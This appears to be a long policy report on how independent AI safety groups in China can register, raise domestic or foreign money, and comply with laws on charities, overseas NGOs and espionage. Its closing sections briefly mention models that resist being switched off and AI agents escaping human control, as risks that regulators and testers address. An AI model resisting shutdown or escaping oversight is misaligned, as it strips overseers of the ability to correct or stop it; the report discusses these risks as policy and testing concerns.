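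The founders must get the supervisory unit's consent before they can apply to register. An AI group would most obviously ask the city's science and technology commission or its industry department. The unit reviews the proposed name, purpose, activities and leaders, and continues to supervise the group after registration. A group that wants to close must submit the unit's written consent, among other documents, according to ifeng's *中国进一步健全社会组织退出机制* (2026), which reports on new official guidance on deregistration.

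No department has to sponsor a group. An official who agrees to gets little credit if the group does well, and may have to explain himself if it publishes something embarrassing, so refusing is safer. AI safety groups are even easier to refuse because the subject touches technology policy, online content and national security, and each office can fairly claim that it is another's responsibility. Founders who already know someone in the department have much better odds, which favours professors over recent graduates.

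### Who can skip the supervisory unit

In 2016 the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions that let some groups register directly with the civil affairs authorities. The text, which appears in Xinhua's *关于改革社会组织管理制度促进社会组织健康有序发展的意见* (2016), covers four kinds of group:

- industry associations and chambers of commerce;
- science and technology groups that do academic research or exchange in the natural sciences and engineering;
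- charities that help with needs such as poverty, old age, illness, disability, disasters and schooling;
- community groups that serve local residents.

Every other group stays under dual control. Even for these four, the heading in gongyichina's *Part 5/10 Translation of Major New Policy Document on Reform* (2016) reads only "Prudently moving forward with direct registration".

The science and technology category is the closest fit for an AI policy group. A team that tests models or studies their inner workings could call this engineering research. A team that writes about regulation, company conduct or treaties would struggle to do so, because the exemption covers natural science and engineering and does not mention policy. A group that does both could describe only its technical work when registering, but its policy reports might then fall outside the scope of business recorded on its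 registration certificate. Under the revised regulations, foundations can register directly only if they work in one of five welfare fields, which do not include science.

Local rules can be looser. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市社会组织管理办法* (2014) let most groups register without a supervisory unit, except those that need prior approval by law, such as private clinics and training schools. A policy group there could at least have applied on its own. It is unclear how freely Guangzhou has applied this rule since the national opinions of 2016, and the rule does not help a group in Beijing.

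### The Charity Law and its clause on the party

The Charity Law of 2016 created "charity" as an extra legal status that an association, a social service organisation or a foundation can hold. Its definition of charity is broad enough for AI safety, because the text in China Daily's *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) includes developing science, preventing pollution "and other public hazards", and other public interest work. A group that meets this definition is still subject to dual control.

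A foundation with charitable status can apply after a year for permission to raise money from the public, and online appeals must go through approved platforms. Donors can deduct a gift only if the finance, tax and civil affairs authorities have separately accepted the recipient as eligible, so a new charity may not be able to offer tax-deductible receipts from the start.

The Ministry of Civil Affairs' *慈善组织信息公开办法* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires charities to publish their charter, decision-makers, main donors and accounts on a national website. The ministry's *关于慈善组织开展慈善活动年度支出、管理费用和募捐成本的规定* (2026) counts the pay of people who carry out a charity's projects as charitable spending, so a research group need not count all its researchers' salaries as overheads.

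The clause in China's Charity Law that puts charity work under the Communist Party's leadership dates from a 2023 amendment. The NPC Standing Committee's *Amending the Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a decision of China's legislature on 29 December 2023, added it as a new first paragraph of Article 4. The amended law took effect on 5 September 2024. The original Article 4, which China Development Brief (2016) published in Chinese and English, required charitable activities to be lawful, voluntary, honest and non-profit, but did not contain the clause. ChinaTalk's essay on safety funding nevertheless quotes it in its account of the 2016 law.

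An official commentary on the draft, hosted by NPC Observer (2024), explains that the clause carries the constitution's provisions on party leadership into charity law. It probably changed daily practice less than its wording suggests, because the party had been pressing non-profits to set up party branches for years. *UPR Stakeholders’ Submissions Flooded with PRC-Sympathetic Reports*, by staff of the CECC, an American congressional commission, found 27 charters of mainland organisations online, and 24 of them required loyalty to the party. All those with a known date were adopted after 2014. These organisations had sent the United Nations reports favourable to Beijing, so they are hardly a typical sample. But the Beijing municipal government's model charter for associations, *北京市社会团体章程示范文本*, also contains a clause on party leadership. Groups without a supervisory unit may delete the model's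 passages about such units.

The 2023 amendment also tightened disclosure rules. According to China Development Brief's *Key points of China’s Amended Charity Law*, charities must now report their fundraising costs and give details of any work with overseas bodies.

### A programme inside another body

Under the association regulations, a group does not have to register if a university, company or other body has approved it and it is active only inside that body. University AI safety centres work this way. The host supplies the bank account and employment contracts. If the host has its own foundation, donors can give through the foundation and may get a tax receipt.

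A registered association can also set up a branch, such as an expert committee on AI safety. Under stricter rules in force since 1 August 2026, a branch may not call itself a centre or an institute, or set up branches of its own. It must also uphold the party's leadership and have suitable staff and premises, according to *中 사회단체도 ‘당 영도’ 명시… 당국 통제력 강화* (2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

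For a group that already has a donor, a special fund inside a foundation may be more useful. Under the Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau's *上海市基金会专项基金管理办法* (2026), the foundation's council approves the fund, which must support work within the foundation's registered scope. The fund has no legal personality, and the foundation is responsible for everything it does. The group avoids the cost of having its own foundation, but the foundation has good reason to check each report before publication.

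All these arrangements cost little and give the group some protection. But the host decides whom to hire and can end the programme by an internal decision, so a hosted group is not independent in the ordinary sense.

### Staying unregistered

Friends who meet to read papers don't need a legal form. If they take a public name, recruit members, hold events and collect money, the authorities may treat them as an "illegal social organisation". Civil affairs offices can ban such a group and confiscate its assets.

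The authorities stepped up their campaign against these groups in 2021. From 2021 to 2025 the ministry dealt with more than 8,000 illegal organisations, an average of about 1,600 a year, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国活跃社会组织数量下降 民政部出台注销指引* (2026). Over the same period it also cleaned up 75,000 "zombie" organisations, which had registered but no longer did anything. The campaign continued at nearly the same pace in the first half of 2026, when officials dealt with 702 illegal organisations, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国民政部：全国性社会组织勿为非法社会组织站台或代言* (2026). They ordered 399 to dissolve, put 163 on lists of suspect groups, banned 63 and guided 77 towards registration.

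The ministry is unlikely to target an AI reading group. In 2026 it has concentrated on bodies that feign official backing by putting words such as "China" or "national" in their names, including a self-styled "China Education Research Society" that it shut down. For a small group with ambitions, the indirect effects of being unregistered are a bigger worry. The ministry has told national social organisations not to fund illegal ones, lend them bank accounts or rooms, hold joint events with them, or give leading posts to people who have taken part in their activities. Influence in this field often comes through seats on official committees, so an unregistered group could count against its founder years later.

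### Why a company is easier

A company registers with the market regulator and needs no supervisory unit. The regulator mostly checks documents and the proposed line of business, and nobody has to endorse the founders' views on AI. China's legislature overhauled the Company Law in 2023, effective 1 July 2024 (NPC Observer, *Overview of New Amendments to China's Criminal Law & Charity Law*, 2023). An ordinary limited company can have up to 50 shareholders and generally needs no minimum capital, but shareholders must now pay in their pledged capital within five years.

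A group registered as a company can hire people, sign contracts and publish reports. It doesn't have to name its clients, whereas a charity has to disclose its main donors. This may partly explain why outsiders know so little about Concordia AI's income, though Concordia has not said publicly that it is a company. Some Chinese environmental groups also registered as companies.

A company cannot appeal to the public for donations or give tax receipts, and any gift it receives counts as taxable income. Its shareholders own it, so they could sell it or drop its public purpose. Regulators can also revoke its licence, and censors can remove what it publishes. The advantage of a company is that it needs no sponsor's consent to start or keep operating.

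| Form and main law | Who approves it | Minimum requirements | Donations and tax receipts | How it can close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association (1998 regulations, revised 2026) | Supervisory unit, then civil affairs | 50 people or 30 organisations; 30,000 yuan if local | Can take gifts; receipts if eligible | Members' vote, or loss of registration |
| Social service organisation (1998 regulations) | Supervisory unit, then civil affairs | Suitable funds, staff and premises | Can take gifts; receipts if eligible | Council's decision, or loss of registration |
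| Foundation (regulations revised 2026) | Usually a supervisory unit, then civil affairs | 4 million yuan in Beijing; full-time staff | Can take gifts; receipts if eligible | Council's decision, or loss of registration |
| Company (Company Law) | Market regulator | One shareholder; no general minimum capital | No public appeals or receipts | Shareholders' decision, or loss of licence |
| Programme inside another body (host's rules) | The host | Whatever the host asks | Through the host or its foundation | Host's decision |
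| No registration | Nobody | None | No lawful public appeals or receipts | Members stop, or civil affairs bans it |

### Five graduates in Beijing

Suppose five graduates in Beijing want to publish research on AI risk and employ two people. At 20,000 yuan a month each, plus about a third for social insurance and housing contributions, the two employees cost about 640,000 yuan a year. An office, an accountant and computing add 110,000, bringing the total to 750,000. These figures are illustrative, but a group with paid staff would need about as much money under any legal form.

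To form an association, the graduates would have to find 45 more members, who could then vote them out. A foundation would need 4 million yuan up front, more than five years of their budget. A social service organisation would suit them and cost little to set up, but they would need a supervisory unit and might spend a year looking for one without success. If a professor hosted them, they could start soon, but the university would be the employer and could object to what they wrote. If they did not register, they would have no organisation to employ the two researchers or pay into their pensions and health insurance.

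If the five registered a company, each could pledge 20,000 yuan, and they could probably open within weeks. They would then have to earn 750,000 yuan a year, for example from three consulting contracts of 250,000 each. If those contracts took up half the employees' time, the group would be paying two salaries for one person's worth of independent research, which is the main drawback of the company form.

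Losing tax receipts would matter less with corporate backers than with individuals. A profitable firm that pays tax at the standard 25 per cent and gives 750,000 yuan to an eligible charity normally saves up to 187,500 yuan in tax. If it gave the money to the graduates' company, it would save nothing. But if it spent the money on genuine research or advice from them, it could deduct the fee as a business expense and save as much tax. A wealthy individual has no such option, so the company form pushes a group towards selling services to firms.

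A company is also an easier legal form to leave. Its shareholders can divide what remains after it pays its debts, whereas a public-interest non-profit's remaining assets must go to a public purpose or a similar organisation. The graduates could later ask a foundation to host a fund for them, or try again for non-profit status once an official knew their work. Until then they would depend on their customers, and the firms most likely to pay for advice on AI risk are the AI developers whose models they want to write about.

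## What happens when the money or the partner is foreign?

The five graduates who registered a company might look abroad for the 750,000 yuan a year they need. A foreign business could hire them as consultants fairly easily, but a foreign charitable foundation would find it much harder to pay them. Under the Overseas NGO Law, in force since January 2017, a foreign non-profit may work in mainland China, or pay others to work there, only if it has a registered office or a Chinese partner that files the activity with the police. A company cannot be that partner. A small group that registers as a company to avoid needing a government sponsor therefore loses access to most foreign charitable funding.

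### The two lawful routes

China's legislature passed the law in April 2016 by 147 votes to one, and the Ministry of Public Security was its main drafter, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities*. Foreign non-profits deal with the police rather than the civil affairs authorities, who handle domestic ones.

The law, which ChinaFile publishes in Chinese and English as *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Activities*, covers foundations, associations, think tanks and other non-profit, non-governmental bodies legally established outside the mainland. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *China Philanthropy Law Report* (2024) includes bodies from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan in this definition. Effective Altruism Hong Kong would therefore probably count as an overseas NGO if it ran a course across the border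 in Shenzhen.

Overseas NGOs may work in fields such as science, education, health and environmental protection. They may not carry out or fund political or profit-making activities, and the law does not define "political". A technical workshop on testing models is probably safe, while a campaign for China to sign an AI treaty probably isn't. A seminar on how Beijing ought to regulate its laboratories might or might not be allowed, depending on the official who reviews it.

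A foreign non-profit that wants to work in China for years can register a representative office. It must have existed and been active abroad for at least two years, and it needs the consent of a supervisory unit on an official list. It then applies to the provincial police, who have 60 days to decide. Each December the office submits its plan for the coming year to the supervisory unit, and each January it submits a report on the past year with audited accounts. The police receive both, along with details of everyone the office employs in China.

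A foreign non-profit without an office in China can run a "temporary activity" with a Chinese partner, which must be a state body, a mass organisation such as an official trade union, a public institution or a social organisation. The partner must get any approvals it needs and file the activity with the police at least 15 days before it starts. The activity can last up to a year, and the partner must file again to extend it. The English version of the law on ChinaFile applies the one-year limit only to emergencies such as disaster relief, but the Chinese text applies it to every temporary activity.

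All the money must pass through the office's registered bank account or, for a temporary activity, through the partner's account, with separate bookkeeping. Overseas NGOs may not raise donations in the mainland or, with few exceptions, recruit members there. The membership rule would make it hard for an international student network to open a Beijing chapter.

### What the police can do

When the police suspect a breach, they can question the people involved, search premises, copy documents and seize property. They can look at the bank accounts of anyone connected with the case, but need a court's approval to freeze the money unless they suspect a crime. They can close an office or ban a temporary activity, and the NGO then can't return for five years. For serious matters, such as funding political activities, they can detain those responsible for up to 15 days even if there was no crime.

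Chinese recipients face penalties too. Anyone who knowingly accepts money from an overseas NGO that has neither an office in China nor a filed activity, or who acts as its agent, risks a warning and losing the money. In serious cases the police can detain them for up to ten days. The word "knowingly" protects recipients whose funder misled them about its status, but not students who took money from an American foundation without asking whether it had filed the activity.

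### Three ways to give 200,000 dollars

An American foundation with no office in China cannot legally give $200,000 directly to a reading group of eight students in Beijing, and the students cannot legally accept it. The group can't file the activity either, because it has no legal identity. A university or registered association would have to act as partner unit, take the money into its own account and run the reading group as its project. The partner must agree, and in practice so must the police, who might reasonably question the size of the grant. If the partner is a social organisation, its own supervisory unit also has to approve, according to ICNL. The students would get a budget but lose much of their independence.

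The law doesn't mention the internet, so it is unclear whether a foreign non-profit that gives Chinese students free places on an online course is carrying out an activity in the mainland. It also sets no minimum amount for a gift to count as funding. In 2023, Lao Mein tried to put CSAGI, the small alignment group, in touch with effective altruists who might pay for its work. A direct grant from a foreign non-profit would have exposed the group to these penalties.

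A laboratory at a public university is the easiest recipient because the university, as a public institution, can be the partner unit. If the work starts on 1 September 2027, the university signs a written agreement with the foundation, obtains the approvals it needs and files by 17 August. The filing includes proof that the foundation legally exists, the budget, evidence of the money's source and the university's bank details. The project must end by 31 August 2028, and the two sides then have 30 days to report how they spent the money.

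A doctoral student needs three or four years, so the university would have to file three or four times. The foundation could promise money for the later years but couldn't be sure of delivering it. Formally, the university only has to notify the police, but ICNL reports that the police sometimes ask for more information or decline to accept a filing, which amounts to a refusal.

The foundation might try to avoid the filing by paying an American university to work with the laboratory. Article 53 leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese schools, hospitals, academic organisations and institutes of science and engineering to other state rules. A grant-making foundation isn't one of these, and a policy think tank probably isn't either. The law also forbids disguised funding, so the American university would have to be a real collaborator and not just pass on the money.

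The company is the hardest case to judge. It can't be a partner unit, and a grant to it might count as funding a profit-making activity. The foundation could instead buy $200,000 of research under an ordinary service contract, which would need only the company's agreement and a bank willing to process the payment. But an overseas NGO without an office or a filing may not fund activities in the mainland or "entrust" them to anyone there. This rule presumably doesn't stop a foreign charity from paying a Chinese hotel or printer, but a study of Chinese AI policy, on questions the foundation has chosen, is much closer to what the drafters wanted to control. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the foundation to file the project through a university, which could then hire the company. The university would have to agree and could ask for changes to the study.

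The law does not cover fees from foreign companies, because companies are not non-profits. The consulting fees from Hong Kong and Singapore that Concordia AI disclosed in 2024 are therefore among the safest kinds of foreign income for a Chinese group. But if a group set up a non-profit arm in Singapore, that arm would be an overseas NGO, and its payments to colleagues in Beijing would raise the same questions as the American foundation's.

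### Who has used the routes since 2017

Foreign non-profits have kept both opening offices and filing temporary activities. In July 2022 they had 611 offices in the mainland, excluding 46 that had closed, and had filed 4,273 temporary activities, according to ICNL. By March 2026 there were 728 offices, according to *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a briefing from the American law firm Morgan Lewis. Foreign groups opened 62 of them in 2025, the most in five years. *Mark Sidel on China's Oversight of Foreign NGOs* (Kuo, 2025) gives a higher figure of 779 for January 2025, which probably includes offices that had already closed. It also reports more than 6,600 temporary activities by then, which means foreign groups filed about 930 a year after July 2022, compared with fewer than 800 a year before.

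Most of the offices are not charitable in the Western sense. *Enforcing Boundaries*, a draft paper by Ye and Heiss (2024), analysed all 593 active offices that foreign groups had registered by the end of 2021. Trade bodies and industry associations accounted for 301 (51 per cent), and charitable and humanitarian groups for 74. In 2021, trade and industry groups opened nearly 80 per cent of new offices, according to ChinaFile's *The Major Questions About China's Foreign NGO Law Are Now Settled* (2022). About half of all temporary activities involved education, and about half were started by groups based in Hong Kong.

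These figures give only a rough idea of how many foreign groups work on technology or policy. Ye and Heiss have a category for science and technology, which includes professional bodies such as the Royal Aeronautical Society, but no category for policy research. The 218 offices that were neither commercial nor charitable were split among six categories, so only some of them can have been in science and technology. ChinaFile stopped updating its own classification in 2022.

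No foreign human rights organisation had registered an office in China by the end of 2021, and foreign groups generally avoided media and religious issues as well. The public data include only successful registrations, so it is hard to tell whether supervisory units turned such groups down or the groups never applied.

Even in a permitted field such as environmental protection, a foreign group that officials find awkward may not get an office. The Nature Conservancy, which stresses science and cooperation with governments, got one in May 2017, with the state forestry administration as its supervisory unit and permission to work in 27 provinces. Greenpeace, which runs public campaigns against governments and polluters, never did. Ye and Heiss found that it had instead filed 67 temporary activities, more than ten a year. A foreign AI safety group that publicly criticised Chinese developers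 could probably expect similar treatment, if it found partners at all.

A foreign group that works quietly on technical questions now has better prospects in Shanghai. Morgan Lewis reports that since January 2026 the authorities of Lin-gang, a special economic area in the city, have been able to act as the supervisory unit for foreign non-profits in technology and most economic fields. They also offer to repay half the cost of some activities, up to 2 million yuan for a global event, and to help with access to the foreign internet for research. A foreign institute that tests AI models could plausibly qualify, but one that writes about treaties might struggle to call itself a technology group, just as Chinese policy groups do when they try to register without a supervisory unit.

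### From foreign to domestic money

According to ChinaTalk, Shawn Shieh, affiliated with the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits that had relied on foreign donors for 80 to 90 per cent of their funding got the same share from domestic donors in the years after the law. ChinaTalk doesn't give the number of groups he studied, how he chose them or whether the percentages come from accounts or from people's estimates. Most social organisations in China have probably never had a foreign donor, so the finding must apply only to the minority that foreign funders once supported.

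The percentages also don't show whether Chinese donors replaced the lost money. For example, a group might have had a budget of 1 million yuan, with 850,000 from abroad. If Chinese donors replaced the foreign grants, it might still have 1 million yuan, with 850,000 from domestic sources. But if it lost nearly all its foreign grants and kept its original 150,000 yuan of domestic funding, about 85 per cent of its income would also be domestic, and its budget would have fallen by more than 80 per cent.

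Other research suggests that some Chinese NGOs raised more money at home while others lost income. *State-Sponsored Activism*, a study based on interviews at 16 law-related NGOs still operating in 2021, found that some had expanded their domestic funding. It could not include groups that had already closed, so its findings make the sector look better off than it was. Yin (2025), in *High-level landscape analysis of civil society support ecosystems*, interviewed people at 18 Chinese organisations and described sharply falling income across the sector, partly because of the pandemic and the weak economy. She heard that the Ford and Parker foundations had withdrawn or planned to cut their funding, and that Chinese groups with foreign money might face closer scrutiny. She chose her sample through existing contacts and did not interview international donors, so her account of their decisions is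 second-hand. It suggests that, besides the law, donors are influenced by a growing view that China is too rich to need development aid.

AI safety groups mostly formed after these changes had begun. Chinese environmental and legal groups could use foreign grants to train staff and build a reputation before the law took effect. Concordia AI and the student groups that came later had no such period. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing would be unlikely to allow large-scale foreign funding of Chinese organisations even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risk.

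### Espionage, data and travel

A Chinese group that takes no foreign money still has to be careful about what it tells foreigners. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, extends the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents, data and materials that bear on "national security and interests", a phrase the law doesn't define. Two months earlier, state security officers raided Capvision, a consultancy that put paying clients in touch with Chinese experts, and state television accused it of helping foreigners obtain sensitive information.

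Sharing published papers carries little risk. It would be far more dangerous to pass on an unpublished weakness in a model that government offices use, or the number of advanced chips at a state laboratory, but foreign safety researchers might well ask about either. Chinese researchers who are unsure where the legal limits lie will probably share less than the law allows.

Data rules also affect joint research. Morgan Lewis warns foreign non-profits that officials look closely at transfers abroad of sensitive personal information and "important data", the official term for data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest. Rules issued in March 2024 exempted academic cooperation data that contain neither personal information nor important data. A Beijing team could normally send a foreign partner its benchmark scores, but it would need to check the rules before sending real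 users' conversations with a chatbot or fellowship applicants' identity documents.

Chinese social organisations must also report their international contacts and seek approval for visits, cooperation and foreign donations, according to ICNL. Companies are not social organisations, so these particular duties don't apply to them, which is another reason for a small group to register as a company.

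Meeting abroad doesn't always avoid the Overseas NGO Law. The law applies to activities in the mainland, but ICNL reports that some provincial police have treated it as covering foreign funding for Chinese non-profits to attend events elsewhere. It is unclear how many have done so. A foreign foundation that pays a Chinese group's airfares to a safety conference in Singapore may be expected to file in one province but not in another.

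### Caution on the Western side

Western law seldom forbids grants to Chinese safety groups outright, but it adds administrative work. Before an American private foundation gives to a foreign organisation that is neither a public charity nor the equivalent of one, it must usually investigate the organisation and sign a written agreement with it. The foundation must then collect reports on the spending and report the grant to the tax authorities. Universities can produce this paperwork, unlike informal reading groups. The foundation's lawyers would also check the recipient against American sanctions lists, since paying a listed person or organisation can be a crime.

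Export controls restrict goods, software and technical know-how more than money. In early 2025 the United States added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhipu (now Z.AI) to its Entity List, which bars anyone from supplying them with American technology without a licence. Concordia AI has worked with both. A Western researcher can still discuss published work with either organisation, because published information generally falls outside the controls, and the listing doesn't by itself prohibit a grant. But paying for their advanced chips or sharing unpublished technical material could break the rules, and a cautious funder may avoid listed partners.

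Some American politicians want to go much further. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned Americans from developing AI in China or with many Chinese institutions, and from financing Chinese AI development. As drafted, it would probably have covered joint safety research too. Visas are another obstacle. In May 2025 the State Department said it would revoke the visas of Chinese students with links to the Communist Party or studying in "critical fields". President Trump later said he wanted to welcome large numbers of Chinese students, but a student choosing between fellowships in California and Singapore has reason to worry that the policy will change again.

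Government funders have also pulled back. *With US funding freeze, China nonprofits are facing extinction*, a commentary in The Strategist, warned that the freeze threatened organisations that support free speech and human rights in China, and noted that some preferred not to disclose their foreign funding. AI safety groups don't depend on those programmes, but they may still suffer from the association, because Beijing regards such funding as interference by "hostile foreign forces" and officials may not distinguish carefully between American grants.

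Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest donors to AI safety and the funder whose decisions would matter most. ChinaTalk counts Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind among the initiatives that could make safety work in the West much more ambitious, but doesn't report any policy on grants in China. It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving would fund an independent group in the mainland. Even if it wanted to, a grant to a university laboratory would be the easiest to arrange, so money meant for independent groups might end up paying for professors' research.

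## Who pays for independent AI safety work in China?

Foreign grants are so hard to arrange that small AI safety groups in China have to find most of their money at home. Very little seems to be available, although nobody has published a total. Nick Corvino argued in ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026 that this shortage is the main thing holding the field back. More money would probably create more jobs, but by his own figures China has hundreds of billionaires, and none has publicly become a patron of AI safety, as a few rich Americans did.

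### Why Corvino blames money

Corvino thought the main bottleneck was "not ideological but material". He was responding to two opinions he often hears, and found some evidence for each. One is that Chinese people are optimistic about technology, and that the party sees warnings about AI as Western paranoia or a plot to contain China. The other, which returns whenever Xi Jinping mentions AI risk, is that China has been won over to the cause of AI safety.

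Corvino begins with the history of Chinese charity. Giving grew quickly after the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, and corruption scandals followed. In one of the best known, in 2011, Guo Meimei showed off her luxury goods online while claiming a connection with the Red Cross. With the Charity Law of 2016, Beijing sought private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief without letting charities set their own political agendas. People who spoke to him off the record still distrusted charities. China has long ranked near the bottom of the World Giving Index, an international survey of donating and volunteering.

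Chinese donors mostly support causes that officials already approve of. In 2023 health received 37 per cent of donations and education 25 per cent, and 70 per cent of the country's largest philanthropists gave to education. The state therefore does most of the AI safety work, in institutions with other priorities. Corvino thinks this work is valuable but leaves little room for unusual ideas. When he took up the subject in 2019, arguments that are now fairly mainstream sounded like science fiction, and Western researchers could pursue them without first persuading an official. State institutions give more weight to credentials and rank, so a recent graduate would find it harder to pursue an unusual idea there.

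### Where the figures come from

Corvino puts Chinese charitable donations in 2023 at about $21 billion, against $557 billion in the United States. EconoTimes traces the Chinese figures to *Giving China 2024*, by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data, which estimated that social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in money and goods. Companies gave 115.6 billion yuan of this (77 per cent) and individuals 33.9 billion (22 per cent). Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, but nobody has worked out how much of that went to AI safety.

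The American figures appear to come from Giving USA, the standard annual estimate. Individuals supplied 67 per cent of the total, foundations 19 per cent and companies only 7 per cent. An American group can therefore seek money from many more individual donors, while a Chinese group will usually be asking a company.

Corvino estimates Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year, and expects it to rise well above $1 billion in 2027 as AI companies sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since raised more than $80 billion in a record share offering, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *China's AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026). The company keeps that money, so any new donations would come from founders, employees and early investors who sell their shares.

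### What would a proportional share be?

If AI safety received the same share of charitable giving in China as in the United States, it would receive roughly $9 million to $23 million a year. Corvino's estimates of $250 million to $600 million are about 0.045 to 0.108 per cent of the US total of $557 billion, and applying those shares to China's $21 billion gives the range above.

The result depends heavily on the measure used. Western AI safety funding came largely from a few technology fortunes, so billionaires' wealth may be a better guide than total giving. Corvino cites Forbes's count of 539 billionaires in China and 989 in the United States.

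| Yardstick | United States | China | Implied AI safety giving in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charitable giving, 2023 | $557 billion | $21 billion | $9–23 million a year |
| Giving by individuals, 2023 | about $373 billion | about $4.7 billion | $3–8 million a year |
| Wealth of billionaires | $8.4 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $65–157 million a year |

All these sums are probably too high, because they divide giving across the West by American totals alone. The American and Chinese charity totals also aren't directly comparable, because the American one includes gifts to churches, which make up roughly a quarter of it, and the Chinese one excludes gifts that did not go through social organisations or the Red Cross. The calculation also leaves out governments and companies, which account for more of the safety work in China than donors do.

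The five graduates who set up a company in Beijing needed 375,000 yuan a year for each employee. At that cost, $9–23 million would pay for about 180 to 430 people, though fewer than half as many at the salaries Concordia AI has advertised. The sum is unremarkable by Western standards. The British government's AI safety institute launched a single fund of £15 million (about $20 million) for alignment research worldwide, with grants of up to £1 million, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*.

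### What each source will pay for

Rich individuals have the most freedom to fund this work. A Chinese billionaire could pay for a policy institute, through a foundation if necessary, but would then have to answer for whatever it published. Giving a university a laboratory earns thanks from officials and carries almost no such risk. If the money behind Tsinghua's safety hub is philanthropic, it may be the first large private gift to this field, and it went to a low-risk recipient.

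Company money mostly goes to people with academic posts. The payments company Ant Group runs a research fund on artificial general intelligence with the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. It offers 300,000 yuan a project to scholars whose work also meets the needs of industry, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* (2026). That is slightly less than a year's pay for one of the graduates' two employees. AI developers have more reason than other firms to care about safety, but little reason to pay outsiders to find fault with their models. Chinese AI companies are also struggling to find enough money for training, according to Political Wire's extract.

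The state has far more money than any donor. Over the past eighteen months it has committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures, according to Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. One-thousandth of 100 billion yuan would be 100 million yuan, or about $14 million, which is within the range of the proportional share above. But the government is investing this money in companies it hopes will grow, and AI safety groups don't offer that kind of investment.

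State research grants suit safety work better, though not independent groups. The National Natural Science Foundation of China funds research through registered host institutions, mostly universities and research institutes. University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes a call focused on using AI for scientific discovery in fields such as fusion energy, with fairly modest funding per project. Larger national programmes limit how many projects a lead researcher can take on. People who withdraw from a project generally cannot join certain others until its term ends, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"*. These rules suit a professor with a permanent job much better than a start-up whose staff may leave within a year.

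Chinese experts have asked for more funding for AI safety research. In its 2024 report, Concordia AI noted that they had begun to discuss a minimum level. It covered safety funding again in October 2026, in a brief mainly about the talks between China and the United States.

Foreign grants can reach university laboratories, but the Overseas NGO Law keeps them from most groups outside universities. Coefficient Giving was recruiting grantmakers with a China background in May 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. That shows interest in the country, but the new staff may end up paying American experts to study China.

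The only income Concordia AI has publicly described is consulting fees, which any group that registers as a company can earn. Clients will pay for training or help writing a safety framework, but they are unlikely to pay for a study of what regulators should demand of them, or for years of research that may lead nowhere.

Volunteers will work on whatever interests them, including subjects that no client or official would support. Eight people who each give five hours a week work as many hours as one full-time employee, though they lose some of that time to coordination. They can translate papers, write essays and do theoretical work, but they usually can't afford the computing needed to test large models, and a developer is unlikely to give an unregistered group early access to one.

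### The business of passing the registration tests

Chinese regulation has created a steady market for work labelled as safety. A company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* counted more than 6,000 filings, including 67 by Alibaba and three by DeepSeek. An applicant must submit a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords in 31 categories of risk. It must also test the model on a bank of questions (20,000 to 70,000, according to the Wall Street Journal) to show that it refuses the ones it should without refusing too many ordinary ones.

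The same rules apply to Alibaba and a student start-up. Small vendors on Taobao, China's largest shopping site, sell help with the paperwork. ChinaTalk's writer contacted several of them, posing as a start-up from Peking University that had adapted one of Alibaba's models, and was quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). One vendor promised to write the documents in 15 working days, expected the regulator to take about four months, and offered a full refund if the application failed. The customer was still responsible for the model's behaviour. Many local governments offer subsidies that only registered models can receive, and these can cover the vendor's fee.

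Larger firms sell technical services as well as help with paperwork. RealAI offers content filters, monitoring after release, and test attacks to find weaknesses in a client's model. BotSmart tests for "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to evaluate other models' answers. Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase offer similar services, often built on their older cybersecurity products.

BotSmart claims that China's AI safety market exceeded 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion by 2028, growing by 22.3 per cent a year. These figures are inconsistent, since reaching 242 billion by 2028 would take growth of about 28 per cent a year. They also look far too large for registration work. If 6,000 filings had each cost 80,000 yuan, the highest quote, the total over several years would be 480 million yuan, about half of one per cent of the market BotSmart claims for 2024. The company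 presumably also counts much of the cybersecurity industry.

Very little of this money reaches research on loss of control, because customers buy what the regulator checks. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content. A start-up that has paid for a registration has no use for an extra finding that its model resists being switched off, and might prefer that no written record of it exist. Regulators have also done little in response when top Chinese models did badly in tests for dangerous abilities. A small company that builds on an open model that has already passed review also has less to test.

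Some firms go further than their customers require. RealAI publishes research that extends to loss of control, apparently hoping that demand will follow, and it has income from other businesses. Zhipu has said that it used NetEase's services to check a model for dangerous abilities before release. Fangcun AI, the third-party testing company, published an evaluation report in October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

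New regulation could increase demand for this kind of work. A May 2026 government policy listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. If the final version requires a test of whether people can interrupt an agent, every developer will have to run that test itself or pay someone else to do it.

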